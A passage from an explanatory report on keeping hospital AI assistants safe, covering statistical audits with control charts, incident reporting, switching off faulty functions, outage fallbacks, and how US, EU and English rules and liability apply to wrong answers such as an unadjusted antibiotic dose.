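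At Stanford, Shah and colleagues do this for seven automated tasks, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care. They rerun a set of cases with known answers whenever a vendor updates or retires a model. From time to time, they also extract some of the same patients' records again to check whether the data still arrive as before. At Duke, Gao and colleagues add cases to their set as clinicians check them, so that the set covers new uses.

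The team at the Brussels hospital first tests a new model on medical exam questions and on tasks of its own. Physicians from several specialties, whom the hospital calls champions, then use the model in real care for a fixed period, and the hospital releases or rejects it on their advice. Champions ask questions that a fixed test set leaves out, but a few physicians over a few weeks are unlikely to encounter a rare error.

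### The weekly audit and its control chart

Auditing 200 answers a week takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. Software should pick the answers at random, since staff may avoid the tedious ones. Drawing 50 from each of the four types of question ensures that rare types are included. To estimate the overall error rate, the hospital has to weight each type's error rate by that type's share of all questions.

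As in the pre-launch tests, the auditor needs a copy of what the source system held when the assistant answered. The system should save this copy automatically with each answer, along with the model version and the passages the assistant retrieved.

The marking form should also require a reason for every error, because nobody can fix a fault without a clear account of what went wrong. In the Kenyan review, Agweyu and colleagues found that the reviewers' comments on 20 of the 50 hallucinations did not explain the problem clearly enough. Local reviewers are valuable too. One error in Kenya was treating a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although it is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

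Weekly error rates go up and down by chance, so the hospital needs a rule for when to act. A control chart plots each week's rate against an upper limit that chance alone would seldom cross. If the usual error rate is *p* and the audit covers *n* answers, the common limit is:

*p* + 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With a usual rate of 2 percent and 200 answers, the square root is 0.0099, and the limit is 0.02 + 3 × 0.0099, or just under 5 percent. Four errors in a week are normal, and ten or more exceed the limit.

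If an update doubled the true rate to 4 percent, the audit would find an average of eight errors a week, which is still below the limit. The chance of finding ten or more in any one week would be about 28 percent, so the chart would take an average of 3.6 weeks to reveal the change, with a one in ten chance of taking more than seven. At 2,000 answers a day, clinicians would receive about 1,000 extra wrong answers in 3.6 weeks.

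| Audit | Sign of trouble | Average wait to detect a doubling to 4% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 answers a week | 10 or more errors | 3.6 weeks | 2.6 years |
| 200 answers a week, with a second rule | 10 or more errors, or 7 or more two weeks running | 2.5 weeks | 14 months |
| 400 answers a week | 17 or more errors | 2.3 weeks | 5.7 years |
| 50 answers a week of one type | 4 or more errors | 7.2 weeks | 13 months |

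The second rule shortens the wait almost as much as doubling the audit does, and its only drawback is an occasional unnecessary investigation.

The hospital should keep a separate chart for each question type as well as the combined chart, because many faults affect only one type. Suppose a failing roster connection raises the error rate for roster questions from 2 to 10 percent and leaves the other three types unchanged. Across the 200 audited answers, the rate rises from 2 to 4 percent, which the combined chart would take more than three weeks to show on average. A chart of the 50 roster answers would typically show the fault in the first or second week. With four separate charts, the hospital should expect a false alarm about every three months.

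All of these figures depend on an accurate estimate of the usual error rate. If the first four weeks of audits find 16 errors in 800 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.2 percent. The hospital should recalculate the limit after a few months, using only weeks in which it found no fault. Otherwise the limit may be based partly on a bad period.

### Rare errors and incident reports

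An audit of this size is almost useless for finding rare errors, even dangerous ones. Suppose one answer in 10,000 could kill a patient. Hospital staff who receive 2,000 answers a day would then get about 73 such answers a year. An audit of 200 answers a week would include, on average, about one of them a year, with a 35 percent chance of including none.

Staff are far more likely than an auditor to come across such an answer, whether they act on it or catch it in time. The app should have a button for reporting incidents, separate from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, that saves the question, the answer and the data behind it. A nurse on a night shift won't have time to reconstruct these by hand. Someone should also read the reports every day. In Brussels, the team sorts reports as they arrive and reviews them at monthly meetings, which suits slow improvements, but a wrong dose needs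 a response sooner.

Error reports don show how often the assistant was used, and they depend on staff noticing errors, so ten reports in a month could mean a worse app or more alert staff. They also depend on trust, because a doctor who followed a wrong answer may fear that a report will count against her. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care*, which announces the American patient safety organisation's main concerns for 2026, describes a culture of blame that discourages healthcare workers from reporting.

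Even a hospital with perfect reporting sees too few of the rarest errors to recognise a pattern. If a product makes a particular dangerous mistake once in a million answers, a hospital with 2,000 answers a day will see it less than once a year on average. A hundred such hospitals would together see it about 73 times a year, but they would need to pool their reports to recognise the pattern.

ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has taken free, confidential reports of faults in medical devices since 1972. By August 2026, it had expanded to cover AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). ECRI asks hospitals and clinicians to report incorrect outputs and unsafe behaviour, including errors that someone caught before they reached a patient. Its clinicians and engineers investigate each report and share their findings with the person who sent it. If they identify a safety risk,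 ECRI issues a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. Reporting to ECRI does not replace any report that the law requires.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31 percent had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9 percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of a small group of respondents and don't measure how often AI tools err. The most important figure may be the 35 percent who weren't sure whether they had encountered a wrong output, because hospitals rely on many of them to know.

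### Switching off one function

A check is of little use if nobody can act on its result at night. The hospital should make one person responsible for the assistant, with a deputy on duty at all hours, and let either of them switch off a function without calling a meeting. The pharmacy can be responsible for the stock answers and the antibiotic team for the antibiotic protocols, but the alarms should go to a single number.

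The app can respond to some faults without a human decision. If the hourly comparison finds several wrong roster answers twice in a row, the app can stop answering roster questions and show the switchboard's number instead. The hospital should set such rules before launch, because agreeing on a limit is harder once 1,500 people are using the app and switching it off will annoy them.

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool at hospitals in Taiwan that drafts the notes nurses pass on at the end of a shift. During early testing, its language model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers tightened the instructions and had nurses confirm every note, but they judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly.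 They kept using it to summarise radiology and examination reports, which it did more reliably.

### When the whole system is down

A network failure can cut off access to the app, the roster and the EHR at once. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* reports that ECRI ranked chatbot misuse first and unpreparedness for a sudden loss of electronic systems (a "digital darkness" event) second. ECRI's list ranks the hazards it considers most urgent, which are not necessarily the most frequent or severe.

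The night-shift doctor needs a fallback for each of her four questions that works without the network. To reach the cardiologist, she can use a printed list of phone numbers assigned to roles, which will stay correct much longer than a printed roster. To check drug stock, she needs the on-call pharmacist's number. A ward computer can store the protocols and a dosing reference on its own disk, with the date of the last update on the first page.

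The people who answer those numbers also have to be able to handle the extra calls. If a tenth of the 2,000 daily questions concern the roster, an outage would send 200 more calls a day to the switchboard, which may have lost staff since the app took over its work. Newer doctors may never have called it. A drill with the app switched off for about an hour on an ordinary weekday would show whether they know the number and whether anyone answers.

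## Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Suppose the app recommends the full dose of piperacillin-tazobactam to the night-shift doctor for the 82-year-old woman with weak kidneys. The doctor orders it, and the excess causes a seizure. If the app were a medical device, its vendor would generally have had to meet a regulator's safety requirements before selling it. Much of this software probably falls outside device law, so the doctor, the hospital and the vendor have to settle among themselves who should have caught the error.

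### Four conditions in US law

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it applies the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on January 6 and corrected on January 29. To be exempt, a software function must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
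2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Protocol search is similar to one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, which matches a patient's details to practice guidelines. Software that detects sepsis from the patient's record and sounds an alarm is a device, but a tool that only finds the sepsis protocol does neither.

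Questions about rosters and stock probably come under a separate exemption for administrative support. The FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, quotes the law's list of exempt functions, which includes "appointment schedules" and "inventory management". Call rosters aren't on the list but closely resemble appointment schedules. The FDA also gives formulary lists as an example of exempt decision support.

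Dosing is the hardest of the four to classify. The FDA's examples of exempt software include recommendations that are consistent with a drug's approved labelling, so an app that quotes the label's doses for patients with poor kidney function may be exempt. But if the app calculates a single dose for a particular patient, the FDA could regard the answer as a treatment directive, which fails the third condition.

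The January revision relaxed that condition. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. An example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The law firm Cooley concludes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that software giving a single recommendation can now count as "non-device". That goes further than the FDA, which has said only that it does not intend to enforce the rules and could change that policy. The National Law Review points out that the FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. Several antibiotics may suit a patient with sepsis, so a vendor can't safely assume that a tool that recommends only one will qualify.

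The FDA applies these tests to each function separately. One chat window can therefore contain both an exempt roster lookup and a dosing function that counts as a device, and the doctor cannot tell which is which.

### Whether a clinician has time to review the answer

The fourth condition assumes that clinicians can check a recommendation. The FDA accepts that they often can't in an emergency, and it treats software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device. Choosing an antibiotic dose for sepsis is surely such a decision. However, the test depends on the software's intended use, so a vendor's general drug reference may meet the condition even though doctors open it in emergencies.

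The FDA bases its concern on automation bias, which it believes gets worse when a decision is urgent. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the agency's only source is a 2004 aeronautics paper. Better evidence for automation bias exists, but it doesn't fit well with the FDA's distinction between urgent and non-urgent decisions. The physicians in Lahore had an average of more than twelve minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice, so having time to review an answer doesn't guarantee that a doctor will find the mistake.

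The FDA recommends that vendors meet the fourth condition by describing the software's purpose, the data it needs, how it works and how well it performed in studies. It also recommends that the software show when patient data are missing or unexpected. This would help a doctor more at three in the morning, when she is unlikely to read a validation study. The doctor in the example might have stopped if the software had shown "No kidney function on record".

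The FDA also wants users to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. That is difficult with an LLM, because its explanation is also generated text, not a record of how it reached the answer. If ordinary code looks up the dose instead, the app can show the dosing rule from the drug label, the patient's clearance and the result, and the doctor can check all three.

The FDA has not settled its policy on generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes to judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026),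 the paper does not settle which functions count as devices, and formal policy could be months or years away. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way.

The FDA's position is that the maker of a finished device has to evaluate it, even if the maker bought the underlying model from another company. The agency also asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in such a model, for example through contracts. A hospital that buys an exempt app faces the same problem without a regulator's help.

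### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

Under EU Regulation 2017/745, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. EU guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or searches for information. In a 2017 case brought by Philips and the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a function of prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. The ruling interpreted an older directive with a similar definition.

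By that reasoning, an assistant that adjusts a dose for a patient's kidney function is a device. A roster or stock lookup is not, and a plain protocol search probably isn't either. It is less clear whether an LLM that rewrites the protocol as advice for a particular patient is a device.

Daniel and colleagues state, without analysis, that their pharmacy chatbot in Paris is not a medical device under the Regulation, and give this as one reason their study needed no ethics approval. The conclusion is plausible for a chatbot that returned prepared answers about drugs in general. It would be much harder to defend if the hospital connected the chatbot to patients' records and used it to adjust doses.

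Software that informs treatment decisions is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest main risk class, and an outside body must assess it before sale. Because of that requirement, AI software of this kind also counts as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, and hospitals that use them must monitor how they work. For medical devices, these duties start no earlier than August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

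The duties that already apply are lighter and would not have prevented the wrong dose. Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models have had to document them and give information to developers who build on them. Since August 2026, makers of chatbots have had to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also required hospitals, from February 2025, to take steps to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. The Commission later proposed to soften this duty.

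### England's safety standards

England has two safety standards for health software that apply whether or not the software is a medical device. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Under DCB0129, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires hospitals to assess and manage the risks of using the software.

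The two standards divide the work sensibly. For the roster lookup that fails after midnight, the vendor would record the hazard and show how it corrected the date logic. The hospital would check whether it files night shifts in its own roster the way the vendor assumed.

NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance* applies to products that influence, support or manage patients' direct care in real time or near real time. An assistant that answers any of the night-shift doctor's four questions seems to meet that test, including the two questions that device law is least likely to cover. The next table compares the three sets of rules. Its entries are inferences from the rules and examples, not decisions by regulators.

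| Question | Device in the US? | Device in the EU? | Within the English standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who covers cardiology? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Is the drug available? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| What dose for this patient? | Uncertain, and probably yes if the vendor intends it for emergencies | Probably | Yes |
| What does the protocol require? | Probably not, unless the vendor intends it for emergencies | Not for a plain search, uncertain for patient-specific advice | Yes |

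The current versions, 4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160, date from 2018, long before hospitals used LLMs. According to the national review, health bodies need only "have regard to" the standards, although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls compliance "legally required". Parliament has since given the government power to issue standards that health bodies must obey, effective July 2025, and extended this to IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions to use both powers.

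The consultation on revising the standards closed on September 11, 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). In 11 focus groups held beforehand, participants supported keeping the requirements mandatory, identified AI as a gap, and found the means of enforcement insufficient. A hospital can therefore follow both standards fully and still have no specific rule for what to do when a vendor replaces its language model.

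### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It covers governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Reporting of safety events is voluntary and keeps the organisation anonymous, much like reporting to ECRI's network.

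The guidance applies to AI in hospitals generally, so it can fill some of the gap for tools that aren't devices. It is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. It may matter more in court, where a patient's lawyer could use it to argue that a careful hospital would have monitored the app.

### From the prescriber to the vendor

If the woman's family sues in the United States, the court will generally ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have. A wrong answer from the app doesn't settle that question. A competent doctor would probably check kidney function before prescribing this antibiotic to a frail 82-year-old, so blaming the app for the dose would be a weak defence. The doctor would have a better defence if the app had displayed yesterday's creatinine as today's.

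A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. It may also be negligent in its own right, for example if it never tested the app, left an old protocol in the collection or ignored earlier reports of wrong doses. AI has no legal personality in England, so a patient can't sue the assistant. In September 2026, NHS Resolution, which runs the health service's indemnity schemes, published guidance to help NHS organisations understand liability for AI and how the schemes apply.

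The vendor is furthest from the patient and often has a disclaimer. Bot MD offers "instant answers to clinical questions" in Apple's App Store, then adds that the app is "not a replacement for experienced clinical judgment". That warning makes some sense for a dose, because a doctor can compare the number with what she knows about the patient. It makes much less sense for a roster, because she can't use clinical experience to work out that two doctors have swapped shifts.

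A disclaimer may help a vendor in a dispute with the hospital that signed the contract, but the patient never agreed to it. US courts have not settled when product liability law applies to software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is clearer. It covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient will have to prove a defect, an injury and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

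In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt after its website's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why he should have known which part of the website to believe. A court would expect more checking from a doctor than from a grieving passenger, but a hospital that tells its staff to use an app for the call roster could face a similar objection if it blames a nurse for believing the app.

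Britain is still working out its rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up a commission on AI in healthcare and received 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73 percent of respondents disagreed that current regulation is sufficient. They chose to respond, so they may be more critical than the average clinician. The commission's minutes record that members considered unclear liability a significant obstacle to adopting AI. The commission's recommendations came out on September 10, 2026, and the government will respond separately, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

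### The duty to verify

One argument for making the clinician verify answers is that she has examined the patient, may have heard about an allergy that isn't in the record, and can refuse to sign the order. If she could blame the app, she would have less reason to check. Evidence from the Kenyan clinics supports this view, because many of the harmful plans there began with the clinicians, and a clinician should remain responsible for her own plan.

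The opposing view is that the duty to check answers makes staff take the blame for errors that people predictably miss. In the earlier example of 2,000 answers a day, checking every one would take 67 hours of staff time. A hospital that demands this knows that its staff can't do it. The rule would then prevent few errors, but whenever something went wrong, a doctor or nurse would have broken it. The vendor and the hospital would also have less reason to fix the fault.

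*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that US provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Theirs was one of many positions, as the FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The providers also have an interest in shifting responsibility, since hospitals and doctors would avoid any liability that developers accept.

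Their argument is strong for faults in the software but weak for faults in a hospital's own data, which the developer may never see. A fairer approach is to ask who could most easily have prevented each error. The table applies that test to errors described earlier, as a proposal for dividing responsibility rather than a statement of the law.

| Error | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
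| The app names the next night's doctor after midnight | The vendor, by comparing the time with the shift's hours |
| The app quotes last year's sepsis protocol | The hospital, by removing the old version |
| The roster omits a swap | The two doctors who agreed it |
| The app gives a full dose without asking about kidney function | The vendor, by requiring the missing fact |
| The doctor ignores a warning that kidney function is missing | The doctor |
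| An update breaks answers that used to be right | The vendor, by giving notice, and the hospital, by repeating its tests |

Under this approach, the doctor is responsible for verifying an answer only as far as the app lets her check it. If the app shows the roster line or the kidney function beside its answer, it is reasonable to expect her to read it. If the app shows only a name or a number, the vendor and the hospital should bear more of the blame.

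The hospital can write much of this division of responsibility into its contract with the vendor. Besides notice of model changes, it can require the vendor to correct faults by a deadline and to pay for harm caused by its software, and it can refuse a clause that makes the hospital cover the vendor's losses. Both sides also need the record of each answer that the system keeps for audits. Without it, the doctor in the example can't prove that the app's answer was to give the full dose, nor can the vendor prove that the app displayed a warning.
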